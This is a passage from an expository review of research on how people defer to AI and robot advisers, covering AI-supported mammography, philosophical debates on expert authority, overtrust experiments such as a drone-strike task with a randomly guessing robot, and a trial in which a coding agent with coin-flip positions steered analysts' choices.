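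Assisted students also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. They saved the most time when they would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact, because checking a quoted date is much quicker than finding it in a file of about 55 pages. The students had up to ten minutes for each case, while the Los Angeles court's research attorneys spend about four. Worledge and colleagues point out that a tighter limit might make unaided reviewers miss more, making the assistant more valuable, but might also reduce the time it saves.

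The largest test was in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI software between April 2021 and December 2022. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and gave the images a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read them.

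Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (its specificity). According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. These impressive results come from actual patients rather than a simulation.

The health benefit is less certain, because finding slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm also raises the detection rate, although the improvement held for invasive cancers. A stricter measure is the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% lower with AI. The confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial provides some evidence that AI support prevents interval cancers, but stronger evidence that it does not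 increase them by much.

The trial also can't establish complementarity, because it had no group in which the software read the images alone, so we can't tell whether the doctors improved on the software. It does show that radiologists with AI did better than two radiologists without it, which is the comparison a hospital needs if it must keep a doctor in charge. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the marks on the images and how much from deciding which images needed a second reader.

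### When average skill misleads

The supervisor's calculation used a single figure for the robot's accuracy. A robot that is right 90% of the time overall may be right 99% of the time on common loads and little more than half the time on unusual ones. Following it is then an excellent policy for most decisions but a poor one for the rest, and the 90% average does not describe its accuracy on either kind of load.

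Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found this pattern when people and AI software checked the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. Overall, the software was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers measured the software's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and calculating the share of valid runs that gave the most common answer. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the software was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. For the remaining sentences, these figures imply an accuracy of about 92% for the software and 82% for the people.

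Using the people's answers for those 280 sentences and the software's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The improvement is small because the people were about 11 points better on only 15% of the sentences. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it was among those that worked best on these sentences, which slightly inflates the result. Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the people could see evidence that the software had found. These results show complementarity in a task where the machine is much better on average, whereas older experiments tended to find losses in that situation.

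It worked because the software's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. In the quiz, by contrast, players were right only 52.3% of the time when they chose an answer based on the agents' stated confidence. A team can't tell from a confidence score alone whether the score is a good guide to accuracy.

Differences between kinds of task can be even larger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents, which are software, speed up the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents' estimated rate of finishing tasks without human help between 1 August and 18 October was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs models and serves them to users.

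In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A manager who knew only that figure would trust the agents too little with the monitoring and far too much with the code. These are not yes-or-no decisions, so the required ratio doesn't apply directly. The rates also depend on which tasks researchers chose to give the agents, and OpenAI cautions that this may have changed over time. But a 54-point gap between two jobs in the same company is too big for a team to ignore.

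Human experts are uneven too, but in more familiar ways. People expect someone who can solve olympiad mathematics problems to be able to read a clock. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), AI has reached gold-medal standard in olympiad mathematics but is still unreliable at reading clocks, an unevenness that researchers call *jagged intelligence*. A team that judges a machine by its best performance may therefore trust it on tasks it does badly. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the range of tasks a language model can attempt may create the illusion that it is competent at all of them.

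Teams can learn some of these limits by watching the agents. In another part of the quiz, an agent could answer for its team unless the players had muted it beforehand, so they had to decide whether to rely on it without seeing its answer. They muted agents up to 30% more on difficult topics such as music and spatial reasoning. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on throughout.

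### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

Philosophers were arguing about how to treat an expert's word long before machines could be experts. Some hold that the expert's word should replace a person's own reasons, while others hold that it is one more reason, perhaps a very strong one, to weigh with the rest.

Joseph Raz defended replacement in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), a book mainly about political and legal authority. He argued that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by trying to judge those reasons themselves. A directive should then replace some of those reasons rather than add to them. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012).

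Raz supported the view with an argument similar to the supervisor's calculation. He considered someone who makes up her own mind first and then gives the authority's answer some extra weight. If the extra weight changes her mind, she is wrong as often as the authority. Otherwise she is wrong as often as she was before, which is more often than the authority, so she would do better to follow the authority every time. In the crane example, a supervisor who overrides 20% of the robot's answers in disagreements, with no sense of which ones are wrong, is right 86% of the time instead of 90%.

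Jennifer Lackey objects, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) and other work, that if an expert's word replaces everything else that bears on a question, a person has no grounds left for rejecting an outrageous claim from an expert they trust. For example, a nurse who had really set aside her own reasons would send a patient to an occupied room because the robot recommended it. Lackey would instead treat the expert as an adviser, whose word is evidence.

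Defenders of replacement can answer that an absurd proposal is a reason to stop treating its source as an authority. Raz also allowed that clear mistakes, which he distinguished from large ones, might not bind anyone. If exactly one number in a long sum has a decimal fraction, a whole-number total is clearly wrong even if it is only slightly off, whereas a total that is off by thousands may look normal until someone adds up the column again. A person can catch clear mistakes without redoing the expert's work, and so can watch for them while otherwise following the expert.

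Raz's argument assumes that the person has no other relevant information, and much of the dispute depends on that assumption. Someone who weighs evidence perfectly can never do worse on average than someone who always follows the robot, because she overrides a robot that is right 90% of the time only when her own information makes the opposite answer more than 90% likely. Weighing is therefore the better ideal. The argument for replacing one's judgement with the robot's is that real people weigh evidence badly, and whether they do is an empirical question. The hotel-review participants, with a ratio of 1.02, would have done better by always following the software if it had performed at its usual accuracy, but the people identifying birds would have done much worse by always following theirs.

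Philosophers have extended the dispute to AI, especially in medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021), Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue that once AI systems surpass doctors in accuracy and knowledge, doctors will have at least a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with the machine's. But they warn that if nobody can understand how the system reached its answer, the doctor can't give patients the reasons they need to make an informed choice.

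*Experts or Authorities?* (2024), by Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine, argues that accuracy alone does not make an AI system an expert, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. The paper does accept that a person and an AI system can form an expert together if the person has properly integrated the system into her own thinking.

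For a routine yes-or-no decision, this objection doesn't change the calculation, which depends on how often the robot is right, not on whether it understands cranes. Understanding matters more when conditions change. The robot was right on 90% of past loads, but if it can't explain why it called them safe, the supervisor has little to help her judge whether it will be as accurate on a kind of load it has never handled.

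## What makes people treat a robot as the expert

The crane supervisor could work out when to follow the robot because she knew that it was right 90% of the time. People rarely know how often a new machine is right, so they have to guess from other cues: what they have been told about it, how intelligent it seems, whether it has a body, how it talks and whether it is in charge. Experimenters have varied most of these cues, and several improve people's opinion of a robot without making people more likely to follow it.

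### Random advice on whether to fire

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how far people would follow a robot whose advice was worthless. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds they saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were, heard the robot's opinion, answered again, and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers showed participants pictures of children and of drone strike damage so that they would take the task seriously. They also warned that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so holding fire every time was not a safe choice.

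The robot could not process the images. Its program made it disagree with the participant's first answer in half of the rounds, whether or not that answer was right. Participants did not know this, and nobody told them during the task whether their answers were correct.

In the first experiment, 135 students worked either with RoboThespian, a life-sized humanoid robot, or with a projection of it at the same height. When the robot disagreed, the students reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% on their first answers to 53.8%. In 61.9% of disagreements, their decision about the missile went against their first identification. When the robot agreed, they kept 98.8% of their answers and became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was as random as its disagreement.

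The 423 participants in the second experiment took part online and saw every robot on a screen. They reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

These drops cover only the rounds with a disagreement. Over all 12 rounds, the students' accuracy fell by about 9 points, to roughly 63%.

A robot that guesses is right half the time overall, but when it disagrees with a person, it can be right only if the person is wrong, which here was 28% of the time. A student who always gave in would therefore have been right in 28% of those rounds. The students did better than that because they gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. The published figures imply that they abandoned about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones, a ratio of about 1.4. They needed a ratio of 2.6 to end with as many right answers as they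 started with.

In the second experiment, the same calculation implies that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, but the researchers found the opposite using their statistical model. The fall to 41.3% may therefore be overstated.

### Is "overtrust" fair?

The participants clearly trusted the robot more than it deserved and often followed it when it was wrong, but it is less clear that they were being unreasonable. In the first experiment, their confidence in their first answers averaged only 55 out of 100. They tended to follow the robot when they were unsure. Their initial confidence averaged 49 for answers they later reversed and 66 for answers they kept.

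Participants in the second experiment also thought the robot was better at the task, rating its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Someone who believes this should usually switch to the robot's answer when they disagree. For example, if she thinks she is right 60% of the time and the robot 80%, and that their errors are independent, she should expect the robot to be right in 73% of their disagreements.

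She had some reason to think so. The robot told participants that its software could process this sort of image, and it agreed with them in the practice round. In the first experiment, it also turned toward the images as if looking at them. It warned participants that it could make mistakes, but a good human expert would do the same. Few people would expect a university laboratory to pair them with a robot that was secretly guessing.

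If two parties make independent errors on yes-or-no questions and disagree half the time, at least one of them must be guessing. A participant who counted six disagreements with the robot in 12 rounds could in principle have drawn this conclusion. But without feedback she could not tell which of them was guessing, and the researchers had designed the task to make her doubt her own memory. Twelve rounds are also too few to be sure, because even a robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a typical student at least six times in about one session out of six.

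"Overtrust" is therefore a fair description of the result, though it is harsh on the participants. The experiment shows that people can defer to a robot because of a plausible introduction, without seeing a track record, which should worry anyone who introduces machines to teams. It provides much weaker evidence about whether people would keep following a bad robot once they could see its mistakes. Participants were also more reluctant to abandon an identification of "civilians" than one of "enemies", so they did not defer indiscriminately on the decision to kill.

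In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people videos of Furhat, a physical robot with an animated face. The robot told a fictional user to take some medicine at 4 p.m., but the user remembered the time as 5 p.m. Of the 166 viewers who picked one of these times, 68.1% picked the robot's. Wang and colleagues call this a tendency toward overtrust, but the video did not establish who was right, and a stored schedule is often more reliable than a person's memory. More troublingly, viewers often chose the robot's time even when they suspected a malfunction or thought somebody had changed its records.

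### Labels and apparent intelligence

In both drone experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to defer to it. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that people changed their answers because they thought the robot was competent, and that is probably part of the explanation. But participants rated the robot after the task, and someone who had just changed five answers at its suggestion might well call it intelligent to make sense of those changes.

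Better evidence comes from experiments that gave a robot a role or a manner of speaking. Chang, Rea and colleagues (2025) summarise several in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*. An android that looked like a famous professor got people to do questionable things, such as shredding documents, but this depended on whether they knew about the professor's achievements. A robot in the role of experimenter kept people labelling data after they had complained about the tedium. In another experiment, people were more likely to follow a robot's suggestions when its wording signalled expertise than when it only listed facts.

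The professor's android and the robot experimenter got their authority from a person or an institution. Chang and colleagues saw the same effect when they showed 942 people in Taiwan videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, working as a museum guide. Some viewers thought Pepper had authority because it represented the museum. The researchers had instead tried to create authority by making one version of Pepper converse more freely and by making its timing and movement less predictable, so that it might seem unusually capable or even controlled by a person.

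Viewers of that version agreed to slightly more of its four requests, an average of 3.53 compared with 3.42, but reported feeling less authority in the room. They rated the two versions' abilities about the same. The difference in compliance barely reached statistical significance, and the requests were imaginary. About 98% of all viewers agreed to donate 1,000 yen, but fewer might have agreed if it had been their own money.

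A robot may not gain much influence just by claiming to be good at something. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* (2021) describes an earlier experiment in which Shane Saunderson, a robotics researcher at the University of Toronto, compared persuasive strategies. Emotional appeals such as "I'll be happy if you do this" worked best, ahead of rational ones such as "I can count perfectly, so this is the answer." People responded to the emotional appeals even though they knew the robot had no such feelings.

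### A body in the room

The best-known evidence that a robot's physical presence matters is a 2011 experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues. People complied more with odd requests, such as throwing books in the trash, when the robot was in the room than when it appeared on live video. They also gave the physical robot more personal space, but they readily greeted both versions and cooperated with both on ordinary tasks.

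Kiesler and colleagues found in 2008 that people ate fewer calories after health advice from a physical robot than after advice from a robot on video or an animated character on a screen. *The benefit of being physically present*, a 2015 survey of 33 experiments, concluded that robots were more persuasive in the room than on a screen. This conclusion is based on the direction of the effects, not on a pooled estimate of their size.

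None of this shows that a body makes a robot seem more *expert*. Someone who throws away a book at a robot's request might do it out of politeness, or because they assume the experimenter wants it done. The choice has no correct answer that the robot could know better than they do. The drone task did have a correct answer, and the physical robot was no more influential there than its projection. Participants did rate the physical robot as slightly more intelligent (4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.86). But the projection was also a moving, talking, life-sized humanoid, and Holbrook and colleagues suggest that this humanlike presentation may have masked any effect of physical presence.

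The simulated labour ward allowed a sharper comparison, between the robot and an ordinary computer with the same voice. Doctors and nurses accepted the robot's good and bad advice about as often as the computer's. They also trusted the two almost equally, scoring the robot 4.22 out of 7 and the computer 4.16. The quality of the advice affected trust far more, with scores averaging 5.17 after good advice and 3.22 after bad.

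Yet the staff liked the robot better. They rated it significantly higher than the computer on seven of 37 questions about their impressions, including how sociable it was and whether it could be a friend, and rated the computer significantly higher on none. A hospital that judged the robot by a satisfaction survey might conclude that it was the more effective adviser, even though staff had followed the two about equally. The robot's maker, Aldebaran, partly funded this work, so an independent replication would be useful, although the main comparison did not favour its product.

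Making a robot look more human can reduce people's trust in it. *Botson* (2026), a paper on a low-cost research robot, cites earlier work in which many users found highly humanlike robots unsettling and trusted them less than more mechanical-looking ones. A visible face also gave no clear advantage to software that talks through a language model. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared voice-only software with an on-screen virtual human, and trust ratings averaged 7.5 out of 10 for the voice and 7.05 for the virtual human. The difference is too small to show that people trusted the voice more, but the ratings suggest that people can trust a fluent voice about as much without a face.

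### Humanlike speech

The second drone experiment separated humanlike looks from humanlike talk. One group saw the animated humanoid, and another saw a plain machine with cameras, which used the same voice and reacted to participants' choices in the same words. For a third group, this machine explained the task aloud but gave its opinions in a text box. When the robot disagreed with an identification, participants reversed it 67.9% of the time with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the text box.

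If anything, speech mattered more than appearance, but the effect was small. It was statistically significant in the researchers' model but not in a simple comparison of the humanoid's percentage with the text box's, even if every decision is treated as independent. The more striking result is that a line of text from a machine with no face still changed people's minds 65.1% of the time.

Earlier research on software advisers had found that people do not necessarily follow an adviser that seems knowledgeable. De Visser and colleagues reported in 2012 that a more humanlike adviser seemed to know more, but their findings were inconclusive on whether people depended on it more. In the same year, Pak and colleagues found that a humanlike aid for questions about diabetes increased trust among younger adults but made no difference to older adults' trust.

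Language models let a robot respond to whatever a person says, so its manner can vary much more than a scripted robot's. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) describes a robot that persuaded people mainly with short arguments and modest suggestions. It consistently complimented people and avoided criticising them, whether or not they complied. That could make it a pleasant adviser, but users can't judge the quality of its advice from the compliments.

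Responsiveness seems to increase trust. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), a study of 24 people, reports that those who worked with a responsive robot gave it higher trust ratings than a comparison group did. A more useful measure of deference is whether people adopt the robot's mistakes. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) varied a robot's competence and attentiveness while people solved reasoning puzzles. The robot recommended a wrong answer on five of the puzzles, and the study counted how often people gave that same answer. Its main finding is that people will trust an attentive robot even when it is wrong.

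The results from the medicine videos were less certain. In one version, a more sociable robot greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations and showed empathy. Among viewers who picked one of the two times, 74% sided with the robot when it was sociable and 62% when it was curt. The 12-point difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment neither establishes an effect of sociability nor rules one out.

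People can rate a software adviser more highly than a human one without being more influenced by its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a language model or a human adviser. They judged the language model more rational, trustworthy and convincing, and it shared more facts and justified its recommendations more often. But their donations did not differ by adviser, or from those of people who received no advice.

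The language models recommended £36.70 on average and the human advisers £35.90, so similar donations are not surprising. The similar donations from people who received no advice are more informative. People may have had firm views about how much to give, whereas the drone operators were trying to recall an image they had seen for less than a second. The comparison between advisers is also somewhat unclear, since only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human.

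### Robots in charge

Expertise and authority are easy to confuse because some people, such as senior doctors, usually have both. Formal authority comes from a role, such as teacher or boss, while expert power comes from seeming knowledgeable, so even a junior colleague can have it. Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, tested the effect of a role by giving 32 people difficult memory and attention tasks with a physical Pepper robot. Each participant answered, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer.

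For half of the participants, Pepper was the experimenter, calling them into the room and running the session with no human present. For the other half, Saunderson ran the session and introduced Pepper as a helper. Pepper was more persuasive as a helper. According to Popular Science, its persuasiveness was around 60% for both men and women in that role, compared with around 45% for women and 25% for men when it was in charge. With 16 people in each group, the difference between men and women is based on very few participants.

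Pepper was also more persuasive when it offered money for right answers than when it threatened to deduct money for wrong ones. According to the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* (2021), the rewards came before the penalties. If every participant had them in that order, tiredness or growing familiarity with the robot could explain part of the difference.

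Saunderson suggests that people did not accept a robot as a legitimate authority, or felt it threatened their autonomy. Either explanation would fit the drone experiments, despite their apparently opposite results, because the drone robot told participants that the final decisions were theirs, so it too was closer to a helper than a boss. People seem quite willing to think that a robot knows better but seem to object to it being in charge.

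*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a software experiment with community health workers. When a case was clear, advice framed as coming from an authority made the workers slow down and check carefully, while a friendly, story-like framing led them to accept it faster. When a case was unclear, the friendly framing substituted for knowledge they lacked and encouraged them to rely on the advice too much. Making a robot less bossy may therefore lead more people to accept its advice, whether good or bad.

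### Trained users and novices

The students in the drone experiment gave up about half of their right answers when a robot disagreed, and novices in a mock fire followed a robot down unsafe routes. The staff on the simulated labour ward accepted only 12.7% of the robot's bad proposals. Training may not explain this difference, because the tasks were very different. The staff could see the state of the ward while they decided, whereas the students had to rely on a fading memory to judge the robot's answer. Gombolay and colleagues also had no group of novices for comparison.

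Some of the ward's bad proposals were also harder to spot than others. The program chose at random between impossible recommendations and ones that were feasible but poor, such as sending a patient to triage just after surgery. The published results combine the two, so they do not show how well staff handled the feasible ones, which were harder to spot. After the advice finished, staff took an average of 2.35 seconds to respond to bad advice and 2.05 seconds to respond to good advice. They could read the advice on the screen while the voice was speaking, but the speed of their responses still suggests that they were recognising bad assignments more than working through the alternatives.

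Comparisons within a single task are more informative, though the samples are small. Among the health workers, the less experienced followed 97.4% of the friendly chatbot's advice, and the more experienced were about 15% less trusting, but that difference was not statistically significant. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals using AI software. Experts more often broke the work into parts, steered the software and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often delegated the work, copied the result and checked it only superficially. Experts still faced a trade-off, because people tended to complete less of the task when they worked in ways that preserved their understanding.

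Novices can also err by interfering too much. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a robot exploring on its own and could step in when they thought it needed help. Novices' confidence in their interventions averaged 7.0, close to the experts' 6.8 and well above the 4.2 of people with intermediate experience. Only 19 people gave confidence ratings, so the exact averages may not hold up. The novices' interventions were worse than those of experienced operators, and in some scenarios worse than leaving the robot alone. These novices had the opposite problem from the drone operators, because they were too sure of themselves to leave a competent robot alone.

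## What a proposed solution does to a person's own judgement

A planner who starts with a blank schedule has to work out what is possible, but if a robot has already filled it in, she mostly has to check it for mistakes. Checking is usually easier, which is why proposals save time, but it changes what she looks for and can change what she concludes.

A machine's proposed solution can influence a person's judgement through two processes. Automation bias leads people to favour a suggestion because a machine made it. *Anchoring* pulls people's judgement toward the first number or option they see. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974 and found that even an irrelevant number could pull people's estimates toward it. Anchoring also happens without machines, for instance when the first figure mentioned in a meeting sets the range for the others. When a machine gives its answer first,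 both processes can affect the person's judgement, and most experiments can't separate their effects.

The main experiments from 2026 all used software advisers, so their results may not carry over exactly to a physical robot.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

People who hand work to an AI agent usually assume they still make the important decisions, as Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (October 2026) points out. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that summary, on 50 professionals in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to work out what caused what.

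The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to every farm or ending it. The board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%. Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code.

The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. Analysts could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of running costs. They could compare the farms' productivity directly, after adjusting for other differences between them, or compare how much it had changed over time. They also had to decide whether to assess the service for all members or only for the farms enrolled in it, and whether to give large producers more weight. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option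 the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. An analyst who ignored the agent would still have agreed with it half the time, so the coin flip in effect decided about 72% of the choices and the analysts' own preferences decided the rest. Both options were defensible, so this agreement shows the agent's influence and does not count as error or over-reliance.

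### The search stops early

The agent told most analysts how it would measure productivity before they had said how they would. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the agent stated its position first on 77% of the choices. On 39%, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, so in many cases nobody argued for it.

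An analyst who accepts the first reasonable option doesn't find out whether her conclusion depends on that choice. Stopping early can still be sensible, because four choices with two options each allow 16 analyses, and nobody could compare them all carefully in an hour.

Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent contradicted them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

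Expertise did not clearly help either. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, notes that neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. But with only 50 analysts, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The analysts also knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had worked in data analysis for two years or less. A farm economist might have had firmer views about whether yield per hectare was the right measure.

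Ma and colleagues observed professionals taking a data-science test that a large US company uses for hiring. Those who delegated more to the AI software were more likely to produce invalid solutions.

### Errors of omission and commission

An error of *commission* is following a machine's wrong proposal, and an error of *omission* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose a robot schedules a lift for ten o'clock, but at ten the wind gauge shows that the wind is too strong. A supervisor who goes ahead because the robot scheduled it commits an error of commission. If the crane's inspection certificate has also expired, a supervisor who would normally check it but doesn't, because the robot gave no warning, commits an error of omission.

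People who make errors of commission often have contrary evidence available but give it too little weight. The farm trial hints at this. The agent's influence raised by 23 percentage points the share of analysts whose recommendation conflicted with their own estimate. For example, an analyst might estimate a gain of 1% and still recommend extending the service. This result was not statistically significant (p = 0.110), so it justifies further study but does not establish the effect.

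Researchers can count errors of commission by giving people wrong advice and seeing how often they take it. Errors of omission are harder to detect because the experimenter has to know what the person would have noticed without the machine. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a 2013 study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used the software. A likely explanation is that they assumed unmarked areas were clear. Six readers is a very small sample, and readers in the Swedish trial of newer AI software found more cancers with machine support. Still, a flawed aid can most harm the performance of people who are already good at a task, because they would have caught what it misses.

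### Estimates move toward the proposal

When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way towards the machine's suggestion. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. All but three were qualified pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI program's estimate on the screen. The program was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

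The AI support helped on average. Without a time limit, the experts' typical error fell from about 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. In a statistical model of their second estimates, the AI's estimate counted nearly as much as their own earlier one (weights of 0.44 and 0.55). People usually move only about 30% of the way toward someone else's advice. The experts also moved toward the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though not as far.

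The 0.44 probably overstates how much the AI's number influenced the experts. They judged each image afresh in the second round, and Rosbach and colleagues had no comparison group that repeated the task without AI. An expert's second estimate will tend to be fairly near the truth, and so will a reasonably good program's, so the second estimates would have resembled the AI's to some extent even if nobody had seen its number.

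Rosbach and colleagues counted clear reversals using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum one kind of genetic test needs to work reliably. They called an estimate correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. The experts made 560 assessments with AI support, and in 67 of these they switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Switching corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

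These changes of mind therefore did slightly more harm than good, even though the AI made estimates more accurate on average. Both can be true because a small move from 24% to 26% counts as a reversal, while a large correction from 80% to 50% does not. The AI may not have caused all 38 changes, since an expert who is unsure whether an image shows 24% or 26% could easily give a different answer two weeks later.

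The 38 harmful reversals are about 7% of all 560 assessments, not of the experts' correct judgements. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%, according to a 2012 review that Rosbach and colleagues cite.

People can also err by rejecting correct advice. Rosbach and colleagues describe the experts as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their own assessment, whether or not the AI was right. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, which protects them from its mistakes but can also make them miss its corrections. A pathologist who dismisses a correct warning that an image contains too few tumour cells may order a genetic test that misses a mutation.

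### Time pressure

For half of the images in each round, the experts worked against a 10-second countdown. They accepted bad advice equally often with and without it, making 19 harmful reversals in each set of 280 assessments.

When hurried experts made this mistake, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is weak, because the errors varied so much from case to case that a difference of this size between two sets of 19 cases could easily be chance. It is also uncertain whether the frequency stays the same, because 19 cases in each condition are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

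The experts did rely on the AI somewhat more under the countdown. Their average weight of advice, on a version of the measure that always falls between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. This difference was statistically significant, but the experts' first estimates were less accurate under time pressure, and a poor first estimate makes an accurate second one look like a bigger move toward the AI.

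Relying more on the machine when time is short can also be the right decision. AI support cut the typical error by about 3.1 points with the countdown and 1.8 points without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but it fits what one would expect when people have too little time to do the job well alone.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), a first report on the experiment, notes that some earlier studies found more dependence on automation under time pressure and others found less. A countdown is a rather artificial kind of pressure. Pathologists usually hurry because they have many cases to finish, and a planning team may be able to delay one decision to spend longer on another.

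### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person who receives a proposal can also decline to decide until she knows more. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how AI advice affects that choice in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could get advice from a language model, and in three of the experiments some also had money at stake.

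The figures are the share of questions on which people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No AI | With AI | No AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4, advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The researchers chose questions that they expected the model to get wrong, and it nearly always did. When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. Guessing instead of saying "I don't know" cannot explain the drop, because extra guesses can only add correct answers. The AI's suggestions must have replaced correct answers that people would otherwise have given.

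They still felt much surer. In the second experiment, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. The pathologists' confidence also rose with AI support, from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale, but their estimates had improved.

Financial stakes helped a little. In the experiments that used them, participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and lost nothing for declining to answer. With money at stake, those who had to ask for the advice asked for it less often, and people with AI got more answers right. But they still declined far less often than people without it. Judging by the second experiment's figures, someone with AI lost about 38 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for someone without AI and nothing for anyone who declined all six.

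Marcoccia and colleagues argue that access to AI advice is enough to make people less willing to suspend judgement. That claim is too strong, because participants who could ask for advice, with no money at stake, did so on more than five of the six questions in the second and third experiments, and so usually saw it. The results fit better with the idea that seeing a fluent answer makes people feel ready to commit. The effect was just as large when the answer appeared without their asking, which matters for a robot that interrupts with suggestions.

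Taking the advice was also understandable. Participants had no reason to think someone had picked questions the model would fail, and an adviser that is usually right should make people say "I don't know" less often. Some stronger models the researchers tried were often right on all but the hardest question. So the experiments show that a confident wrong answer can remove the doubt that might have made someone check, but not how often AI misleads people.

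Unlike a quiz player, a planning team can often wait for more information before deciding. If nobody knows whether the ground will support a crane, the best decision may be to send someone to check. The team is less likely to do that if a robot proposes a lift plan that doesn't mention the ground, especially if the plan looks complete.

### The machine's reasons become the person's own

When the analysts explained their choices after the farm analysis, they remembered most of their decisions accurately. But 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, while only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent its views. Those who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

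Experts overlooked outside influences on their judgement long before AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment, published in 1987, in which researchers gave estate agents and students a house's details, including an asking price that the researchers had manipulated. The price influenced the agents' valuations as strongly as the students'. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and cited the property's features and their professional judgement.

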